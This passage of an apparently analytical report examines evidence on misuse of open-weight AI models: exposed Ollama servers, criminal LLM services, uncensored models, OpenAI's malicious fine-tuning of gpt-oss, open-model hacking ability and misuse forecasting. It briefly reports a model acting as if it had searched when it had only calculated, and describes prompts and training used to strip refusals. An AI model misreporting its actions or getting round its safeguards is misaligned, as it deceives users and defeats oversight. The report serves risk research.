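The largest of these scans is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of the security company SentinelOne's research team and Censys, a firm that maps the internet. It found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The other counts are much lower:

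| Scan | What it counted | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Results of one search, September 2025 | 1,139 |
| The same search, repeated | Results in April 2026 | over 25,000 |
| Censys alone | Servers it identified with high confidence | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Every server seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Servers seen persistently | about 23,000 |

The first two rows come from *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter post whose author repeated the Talos search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The author accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains a 22-fold increase. Better recognition may explain most of the increase, however. SentinelLABS found about 23,000 persistent servers in scans that seem to have run from March to December 2025, so the Talos search must have missed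 the great majority of the servers that existed that September. The later count of 25,000 is close to the number that probably existed then.

The count of 175,108 servers is a poor estimate of how many were open at any one time, because more than a third of them appeared in only one observation. Some owners presumably noticed that their servers were open and closed them. Home internet connections also sometimes change address, so a scan that identifies servers by address would count some machines more than once.

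A publicly accessible Ollama server lists its models for anyone who queries it. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, in that order, whether it counted servers, observations or days online. Nearly three-quarters of the model versions it saw used 4 bits per weight, and models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size. Such models fit on an ordinary graphics card. These findings fill part of the gap in OpenRouter's data, where small models made up a shrinking share of use.

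However, the family names seem to describe a model's basic design, in which case an uncensored derivative of Llama would count simply as Llama. SentinelLABS also looked for uncensored use by reading the standing instructions that were visible on some servers. At least 201 servers, or about one in 870, had a standard template telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This count is a minimum, because many servers' instructions weren't visible and a model that never refuses doesn't need such a template.

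SentinelLABS also stresses that 48% of the servers advertised "tool-calling", the ability to ask other software to run code or fetch files. But this is mainly a property of the model, so a server can advertise it even if its owner hasn't connected the model to other software.

The scans show which models a server has and sometimes which are loaded, but not the prompts, the answers or the people sending the prompts, so they don't reveal what the models are used for. SentinelLABS reasonably warns that criminals could use other people's servers to write spam for free, but the scans can't show whether anyone did. The totals may also overstate how many servers outsiders can use. In Censys' *Ollama Drama*, researchers sent two harmless questions to each of the 10,600 servers, and only about 1,500 responded to at least one.

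Open servers are also an unrepresentative sample of self-hosted ones, because scans miss any Ollama server that was configured properly or left on the default setting. For up to a fifth of the servers, SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network, let alone the owner.

### From criminal advertisements to models

Researchers who study crime start with a service offered for a harmful purpose and try to trace it back to the model it uses. In *Malla* (2024), Lin and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to do this. They searched underground marketplaces and forums, as well as public chatbot-hosting sites, and collected 212 services and projects for purposes such as writing phishing emails, building fake websites and attacking software.

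A chatbot's page on a public hosting site may name its model. For other services, researchers had to look for technical clues or compare the replies with those of known models. They identified eight underlying models. Some services used an uncensored open model. Others, which could look identical to the customer, passed each request to an ordinary hosted model inside a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

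The study is mainly of historical interest, since it describes the first year or so after ChatGPT appeared, when open models were much weaker. But it established that a criminal service's name and advertising are poor evidence of which model it uses. WormGPT, the best-known brand of that period, was advertised as using GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021.

### A graph of related models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues studied uncensored models. Testing every language model on Hugging Face would have taken far too long, so they tried to use the relationships between models to infer which ones were uncensored.

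They drew a graph in which each point was a model or a training dataset, and each arrow showed that someone had made one from another. If a model's page says nothing about refusals but names a dataset of harmful conversations as its training data, the model is probably uncensored. The software turned each page's text into a list of 4,096 numbers and added a few more to mark it as a model or a dataset. A type of neural network then combined each point's list with those of its neighbours:

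h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list for a neighbour u, W is a grid of learned weights that transforms it, and αᵥᵤ is the attention value, which sets how much that neighbour counts towards the result for model v. The attention values for each model add up to one. In a simplified example where each list is a single number, suppose a parent model scores 0.9 for being uncensored and a dataset scores 0.8. If the attention values are 0.7 for the parent and 0.3 for the dataset, the new model scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87.

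The researchers trained the network on 1,218 models described as uncensored, 1,218 safety-trained models and 171 datasets. In tests on models with known labels, the network was right 98.9% of the time, while a search for tell-tale words was right 74.2% of the time. It classified 11,598 models as uncensored when applied to a set of 17,104.

About 92% of the 17,104 candidates came from searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", so the graph mostly sorted models that a keyword search had already found. It could not find a model with an innocuous name outside that set. The training examples may also have made the task too easy. The safe examples all came from companies and other official organisations, while many of the uncensored ones came from hobbyists, so the network could have scored well partly by learning to distinguish the two kinds of publisher.

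The team directly tested 84 of the models that the network had labeled uncensored, putting 55 harmful requests to each, and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models complied with 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for 22 models from the other group.

A bigger problem is that the study counts any model without adequate safeguards as "uncensored", including ordinary models that never had any. The most downloaded "uncensored" model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model from the French company Mistral. That model, two others from Mistral and four early general-purpose models from the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads in the study. Most of the people who downloaded them probably had no interest in crime.

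### How strong is the link to crime?

The paper's subtitle refers to "cybercrimes", and its abstract to hundreds of malicious applications. The team searched for applications in three places:

| Place searched | Initial finds | Used or mentioned an uncensored model | Malicious by the team's definition | For hacking or malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directories of AI websites | 853 | 52 | 43 | 10 |
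| GitHub | 1,045 | 229 | 14 | 0 |
| Three underground forums | 16,106 | 32 | no separate count | no separate count |

The team classed only 57 of the 281 websites and GitHub projects as malicious, and its definition includes erotic role-play and erotic stories, which are legal in many countries when they involve only fictional adults. Two people read all 229 GitHub projects by hand and judged that most had benign purposes, such as processing documents or running a voice assistant. The team called 14 of them (6%) malicious and put all 14 under role-play or storytelling, although one is a chatbot that imitates Hitler. That 6% is far below the 25% that 10a Labs got from an automated classifier, but the two teams also defined "malicious" differently.

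The ten websites that offer help with hacking are closer to cybercrime, but the evidence is only what the sites advertise. The team didn't trace an attack to any of them, and one, WhiteRabbitNeo, is marketed as a tool for people who secure software.

Identifying the models was difficult too. The team found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text generation, but could identify models for only 65, using settings pages, user discussions and the data that the sites exchanged with a browser. Fifty-two of those 65 used at least one uncensored open model. This count leaves out sites that hid their models well. Most of the 52 also offered closed or safety-trained models, so a customer's request may not have gone to an uncensored one.

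The most convincing case linking named open models to harmful requests is Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. It had renamed two models from the uncensored Dolphin family, but users' discussions on its Discord server revealed what they were. 404 Media had earlier reported that hacked data from the service contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. But the service also sold access to GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, and the public record doesn't show which model received those prompts.

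On the forums, 20 of the 32 listings advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to run an uncensored model at home instead of paying for a criminal service. These guides are good evidence of interest, since their writers had nothing to sell. But the 32 listings are only 0.2% of the 16,106 the team collected, and a guide doesn't show how many readers followed it.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

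All of this evidence concerns supply and advertising, whereas incident reports start with victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations that have suffered attacks, and on 24 November 2026 it said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors. The attackers used automated frameworks that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. One of these frameworks was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

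The agency attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer access to hosted models, so the statement does not establish what share of the attacks used open models. A victim's own records typically show what an attacker did on the network, but not which model the attacker used.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) similarly states that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. If so, testing whether a model can do something criminals couldn't do before would miss much of the harm, which comes from doing old things more efficiently.

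Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, officials said AI was uncovering far more vulnerabilities but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones. Reports of the autumn's attacks may also have taken time to reach the agency. Either way, a monitor relying on official statements would have learned of the rise about two months after it began.

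The rise in attacks also coincided with a surge in the use of agents for everything else. OpenRouter handled more tokens in each full week after 28 September than in the whole year to November 2025. If a small, constant fraction of agent use were criminal, attacks would have risen steeply that autumn even if criminals' interest in open models had grown no faster than other people's.

### Whose crimes come to light

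Investigators are much more likely to learn about misuse of a hosted model than of one run locally. As SentinelLABS notes, the large providers have teams that look for abuse, and they have reported criminals and state-backed groups using their systems for phishing, disinformation and hacking. No one has equivalent records for models on private computers. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 operations with hosted models and 1,000 with local ones. If providers catch one in five of the hosted operations and investigators find one in a hundred of the local ones, there will be 200 published cases involving hosted models and 10 involving local ones. Someone who counted them would wrongly conclude that criminals overwhelmingly prefer hosted models.

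Studies of uncensored models have the opposite bias. Lin, Li and colleagues searched forums for the names of such models, so they could not have found criminals who used a hosted model. Adding their cases to the providers' cases would not correct either bias, because nobody knows what fraction of the total each method finds.

Advertisements can also mislead investigators. A seller may claim to have a special criminal model but resell access to a hosted one, or may hide an open model behind a new name, as Muah.AI did. Some sellers probably have no working product. Investigators also learn most from people who talk too much, pay with traceable accounts or leave a server unsecured, and these are unlikely to be the most capable criminals.

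The number of advertisements could fall while use increases, because the forum guides showed people how to do without the sellers. Someone who follows a guide no longer needs an account or a subscription, and no longer has a reason to post.

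## Testing gpt-oss before release, and what could be seen afterwards

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to misuse the model to see how well that works. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, two open-weight language models it released on 5 August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

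*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model. Until then, developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which means little when anyone can train the refusals away. On one set of questions about biological threats, the finished gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the team removed the refusals and trained it further, the model beat the experts' score of about 20%.

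### The simulated attacker

The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without making the model worse at general science questions. The team then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

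OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the level that its safety rules call "High". In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere. The team used four main tests:

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Result for the biology version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
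| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answer | Below the experts |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts |

For comparison, the team used a version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High.

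No novices took part in these tests. The tests measure how well the model handles steps that usually hold people back, mostly using harmless questions, so someone has to judge what a score would mean for a novice in a real laboratory. A model that is good at explaining but poor at finding errors might help a novice a lot or hardly at all.

The hacking version improved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text. On harder challenges kept out of training, its score was within the margin of error of the original model's and about three points below o3's. Without hints, every model failed all five simulated attacks on a small network. The paper implies that hints sometimes led to success, while the model card reports no successes even with hints, perhaps because the two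 used slightly different versions. Most failures had little to do with hacking; for example, the model stopped too soon or waited on slow commands until it ran out of time.

A patient attacker could simply try again, so the team estimated how much repetition would help. They fitted this formula to the scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here pass@k is the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are to each other. With p = 0.2 and α = 1, the attempts are independent and twelve of them give a success rate of 93%. With α = 0.5, twelve attempts are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and the rate is 54%. For gpt-oss, the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each one. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching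 public code for weaknesses on a private computer, but would be risky against a live system whose owner might notice.

OpenAI also asked METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. One result was TroubleshootingBench, whose questions can't be looked up online. But the reviewers had no power to stop the release, and they worked from an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session.

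### Marginal risk and its baseline

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other open models. The harm a release adds beyond existing tools is called its marginal risk. Releasing a dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if equally dangerous ones are already available.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework on this idea. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of what the release would add, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons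 was not yet good enough to complete such an analysis. The gpt-oss study mostly supplies evidence for the fourth step, what the release would add, and much less about defences, such as whether companies that sell DNA would catch a suspicious order.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three came close to gpt-oss. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

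The team did not give any of the three rivals the same malicious training. This makes the conclusion somewhat safer, because the study compared a maliciously trained gpt-oss with rivals that could also have been made more dangerous. It doesn't help settle whether gpt-oss could reach High. If a cleverer attacker could have got more out of the model than OpenAI did, the study underestimated its abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple.

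The claim that gpt-oss hardly advanced open models depends a good deal on two rivals that were only weeks old, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI began with R1 as the main open rival, and on SecureBio's own tests the biology version of gpt-oss averaged about three to five points more than R1 with a browser. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, too late for SecureBio to include them. OpenAI then found in its own comparison that they were competitive with gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released the same weights a month or two earlier, their marginal risk would have been higher.

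Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this kind of comparison is "based on a moving target". Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test and a score of 70 would mean serious danger. If each new release beats the previous best by three points, ten developers in a row can truthfully say they added little, and the tenth will have reached 70. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so by checking gpt-oss against its High threshold, so the objection applies more strongly to a developer that only compares its model with others.

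Thinking Machines, an American company, made a similar comparison in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains why it released its open model Inkling in 2026. The company removed the model's refusals and found no new ability to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It also observed that people could already download models at least as strong. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient" and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

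Comparing scores ignores how easy a model is to run, which is a real weakness. R1 and Kimi K2 have several times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, so fewer people can run them. If two models give equally good answers but one needs a single processor and the other needs a rack of them, releasing the smaller one still puts those answers within reach of more people. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they left out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a related problem with rules based on capability alone, since two equally capable models may warrant different decisions if attackers have different alternatives or if defenders can benefit from one sooner than from the other.

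### After the release

People downloaded gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with its refusals removed also appeared. The study's assumption that attackers would remove them was correct, but this was easy to predict because people had done the same to many earlier models.

These uncensored versions don't show whether anyone took the more expensive step of training the model specifically for biology or hacking. Someone who has spent a million dollars on a hacking model would probably keep it private.

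No outcome data exist to test the forecast. Testing it would require a record of attacks, including failed ones, that identified the model each attacker used, and reports of criminal use seldom name the model. For example, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers found open-source AI agents, but it does not name the model the agents used.

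Even a complete record with no catastrophe in it would be weak evidence about how risky the release was. Suppose one expert thinks the release created a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and another thinks 0.1%. The chance of no such attack in the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026 would be 98.7% if the first expert is right and 99.9% if the second is. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely to be right should, after 16 months without an attack, give the second a 50.3% chance of being right. It would take about 250 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the second expert by ten to one.

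Even a confirmed attack using gpt-oss would not show whether OpenAI was right, because OpenAI predicted only that the model would add little to the existing risk. OpenAI could reply that the attacker would otherwise have used Qwen. To assess this marginal risk, an investigator would have to work out whether that was true, without being able to observe what would have happened if gpt-oss had never been released.

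### How the picture aged

The cybersecurity findings went out of date sooner. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it started testing in 2023.

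Open models were improving too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran them on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar result and counted the months between the two release dates.

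GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, which puts it four months behind. In the simulated attack it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, and the simulated network had no defenders. Still, less than a year earlier, every model had failed to complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted completed steps and OpenAI counted completed attacks.

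CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, though still well behind the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives further estimates:

| Source | Ability | Period or date of estimate | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
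| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Models from spring and summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The table suggests that open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. The two organisations behind the last two rows used different tests, so those rows don't show that open models fell further behind over the summer.

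A lag in months is also an unreliable way to predict when open models will catch up, because the same lag means a small difference in ability when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast. Adding AISI's range of four to ten months to April 2026 gives a date between August 2026 and February 2027 for an open model equal to Mythos Preview, but AISI cautions that its result can't predict whether open models will reproduce the April jump. Some evidence suggests that they had not by the summer. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a new open model, could not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average.

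Price may matter as much as the lag. At the prices developers advertised, a long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro didn't get as far, and repeated attempts help less and less. But Wallace and colleagues had treated the need for hundreds of attempts as an obstacle, and it is a smaller one at these prices.

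In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a more practical demonstration with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. These were researchers' experiments, but they involved real software that many people use.

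OpenAI's 2025 results poorly describe what an attacker can do with open models now, though that doesn't make them wrong. If anything, the later models strengthen the case that gpt-oss made little lasting difference, since an attacker would soon have had a better model. The results may also understate what someone could do with gpt-oss itself, because the software around its weights keeps improving, even though the weights stay the same. Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison at the time of release can't settle how much harm will follow, and they recommend explicit triggers for evaluating the difference.

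### What other developers report

Most developers have published no similar tests. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten leading language models, and only the gpt-oss report included tests of tampering, meaning deliberate changes to the weights. None of the reports described work on tracing modified copies.

Even the gpt-oss study tried only some of the ways to change a model. Casper and colleagues note that people can also merge a model with another, remove parts of it or alter its internal signals while it runs, and that researchers haven't established which of these a developer needs to test. Outsiders also can't easily learn from the tests that developers do report. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss and found no clear effect on its biological ability, while other researchers have substantially reduced such knowledge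 by filtering training text. The difference may be due to how much text each team removed, which developers often don't disclose.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed more models in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which miss risks specific to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation", with four criteria suited to open releases. Of 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, only one met all four criteria, and most met none. Casper worked on both reviews, so they aren't fully independent, but counts of one in ten and one in 37 leave little doubt about the general practice.

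The shortage of tests matters more because many people use Chinese open models. Lambert and Brand found that these models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025, the month gpt-oss came out, and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. Even a careful study of gpt-oss provides little information about those models.

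### Two weeks before the weights

To learn how people will use a model, a developer can also watch them use it before publishing the weights. In a staged release, the developer first keeps the model on its own servers, perhaps offering it to a few trusted testers and then to paying customers, and publishes the weights later. Until then, it can still read logs, close accounts and change its mind about publishing them.

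Z.ai did a short version of this with GLM-5.3. According to Axios, Z.ai said when it announced the model on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would test it in the meantime, and customers could already pay to use it on Z.ai's servers.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. The company's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. Unlike gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 was a clear step beyond some of the leading open models, though it was far behind the closed GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 76.5%. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 came first with 84.5%, but its lead of 0.7 points over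 the best closed model could easily be chance, with 1,507 tasks and a single run.

Two weeks is long enough to run more tests but probably too short to learn much about misuse. If one customer in 10,000 would use the model for an attack and 5,000 customers try it before the weights come out, there is about a 61% chance that none of them is an attacker. Criminals also had a good reason to stay away, because Z.ai had announced when they could run the model in private. A longer trial without an announced end would reveal more, but it would also delay researchers' and defenders' access to the weights.

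One intermediate stage would be to let customers fine-tune the model while the developer hosts it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing an open release would want to leave customers' training data largely unrestricted at this stage, to see realistic misuse. Thinking Machines also recommends this stage, and has a commercial interest in it because it sells such a service. The company has not yet decided what evidence should stop a developer from moving to the next stage. Without such a rule, a staged release could simply delay an open release that goes ahead whatever the developer finds.

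By early September, the Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in the previous month, 37 quantized versions and only three fine-tunes.

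## How well the signals and the tests predict misuse

The early counts for GLM-5.3 could be used to forecast misuse. If three fine-tunes in the first weeks mean that few people are adapting the model for attacks, it should rarely appear in later incident reports. Testing such forecasts would require writing them down before the incidents happen and checking them against records that someone else collected.

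### What a fair test needs

The researcher has to choose the measure in advance. Kamachee and colleagues ranked ten families of video generators, and Wan came first on Civitai while Stable Video Diffusion came first on Reddit. Wan then led on the 4chan board, which makes Civitai look like the better measure, but anyone can pick the better measure once the result is known. If someone had chosen the Civitai count beforehand and used it to predict the top two families in order, the chance of being right by luck would have been one in 90.

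The measurement also has to stay the same. Hugging Face revises its public download counters, and Longpre and colleagues warn that their live public dashboard differs slightly from their paper because the public data are less precise than the company's internal logs. A forecaster who relies on a download count should therefore save a copy on the day they use it.

Someone other than the group that predicted the misuse should check whether it happened. The Internet Watch Foundation counted the AI-generated videos that it had itself warned about. A count of LoRAs on Civitai and a count of fake nudes on 4chan are more independent because they come from different teams, although some of the same people use both sites.

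The test also needs a known lead time, the interval between the measurement and the outcome. A signal that rises in the same week as the abuse can confirm that the abuse is happening, but leaves no time to prevent it.

Finally, testing whether a release caused harm requires an estimate of what would have happened without the model. A forecaster can correctly predict that people will misuse Wan without knowing whether they would otherwise have used HunyuanVideo. But someone deciding whether to release a model needs this comparison, because if people would have misused another model anyway, the release may not change the number of victims. Among the cases in this report, only the study of three websites after MrDeepFakes closed made a statistical estimate of this kind, and it concerned a removal rather than a release.

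### Hits, misses and false alarms

Precision and recall measure how well a warning flag works. Precision is the share of flagged files that people later misuse, and recall is the share of misused files that had been flagged.

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 new derivatives and people later misuse 100 of them. A flag catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly marks 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Later misused | Not misused | Total |
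|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 80%, but precision is only about 14% (80 out of 575), so the flag marks about six harmless files for every harmful one.

Precision depends on how common misuse is. If people misused only 10 of the 10,000 files, the same flag would catch 8 and wrongly mark about 500, for a precision of 1.6%. If they misused 1,000, precision would be 64%. A flag that works well on a site full of sexual LoRAs could therefore be nearly useless on a general hub if misuse is much rarer there.

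Whether 14% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A flagged file is 14 times as likely to be misused as a file picked at random, so a moderator with limited time should start with the flagged ones, but deleting all 575 automatically would be hard to defend.

In practice, nobody knows which 100 files people misused. Suppose investigators learn of only 40, and 38 of those are flagged because people who advertise openly are easier both to flag and to catch. Measured recall would be 95%, well above the true 80%, and measured precision would be under 7%, half the true figure. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't correct either error.

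### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study seems to have tested in this way whether public traces of an open-weight model predict its misuse. Mai and colleagues still listed the question as open in November 2026. The closest test concerns hosted models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to forecast how often new versions of GPT-5 would misbehave.

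The team took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. If 30 of 100,000 simulated replies showed one kind of misbehaviour, the team forecast a rate of 30 per 100,000 for that kind. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations.

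For GPT-5.4, the team froze its forecasts before seeing the outcomes, though it had used a software update made after the model's release. Over several releases, when the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For forbidden content, where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

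The method did less well against a much simpler baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same. It beat this baseline for only 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories and was no more accurate on average. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

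Forecasts about open models should also have to outperform a simple baseline, such as predicting that the most popular model will be the most misused. That baseline would have picked Wan too, so this case doesn't show that searches for sexual content add any predictive information to a popularity ranking.

OpenAI's test also has limits that matter more for misuse. Because the same grader produces the forecast and the outcome, any misbehaviour it can't detect is missing from both. The conversations come from ordinary ChatGPT users who let the company use their data, which leaves out most people who want to hide what they're doing. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

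Part of the method could work for open models. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. An outsider could run the same conversations through an open model on the day of its release, and a company that hosts the model for customers could then check the forecast against its own logs. The result would cover only paying customers who use the unmodified model, not people who modify it at home.

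### The cases side by side

The cases in this report fall well short of OpenAI's test. Most of the researchers were counting something for its own sake, not making a forecast, so the table retroactively treats their counts as forecasts.

| Case | Signal or test | Outcome to check it against | Lead time | What it got right | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face records | Downloads and derivatives | No matching record of misuse | Unknown | Which models people build on | Purpose and private use |
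| Add-ons of real people | Files on Civitai and Hugging Face to late 2024 | Fake nudes on a 4chan board in early 2026 | About a year | The two leading families of image generators | Private individuals and edits that need no add-on |
| Video generators | Searches of Civitai and Reddit in autumn 2025 | Videos on the same board | A few months | Wan first and HunyuanVideo second, on Civitai | The Reddit search put another model first |
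| Civitai's ban | Disappearance of hosted files in May 2025 | Posts on three other sites to September 2025 | None | Nothing clear | Surviving copies and a rise in posts elsewhere |
| AI-generated CSAM | Analysts' warning in July 2024 | Videos the same analysts found in 2025 | Roughly half a year or more | A steep rise in videos | The models involved and the fall in still images |
| Uncensored language models | New uploads to Hugging Face | New applications on GitHub | Negative, since applications rose first | Growth in both | The timing |
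| Language models in use | Traffic through a router and scans of open servers | Attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026 | None | A surge in agents of all kinds | Intent and the attackers' models |
| gpt-oss | Malicious training before release | Attacks traced to the model, of which no record exists | 16 months so far | Nothing anyone can check yet | Unknown |

Only the two rows about images and videos on 4chan combine an earlier count with an outcome that a different team observed. Both outcomes come from the same six weeks on a single board, which is for requests and so isn't typical of the places where people share fake nudes. These two partial successes are therefore weak evidence that a general monitoring system would work.

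### Which model, which harm, which victims

Public traces are best at predicting which open model people will use, partly because that choice changes slowly and largely follows popularity. They work less well for language models, because a criminal service can hide or rename the model it runs. They also lag for new models, which may attract abusers before anyone has uploaded a derivative.

A trace predicts the type of harm better when the file is more specialised. A LoRA trained on explicit pictures of one actress has few uses. People can use a language model without refusals for many things, including fraud, hacking and erotic fiction, so a rising count of uncensored models is a poor guide to which of these will increase.

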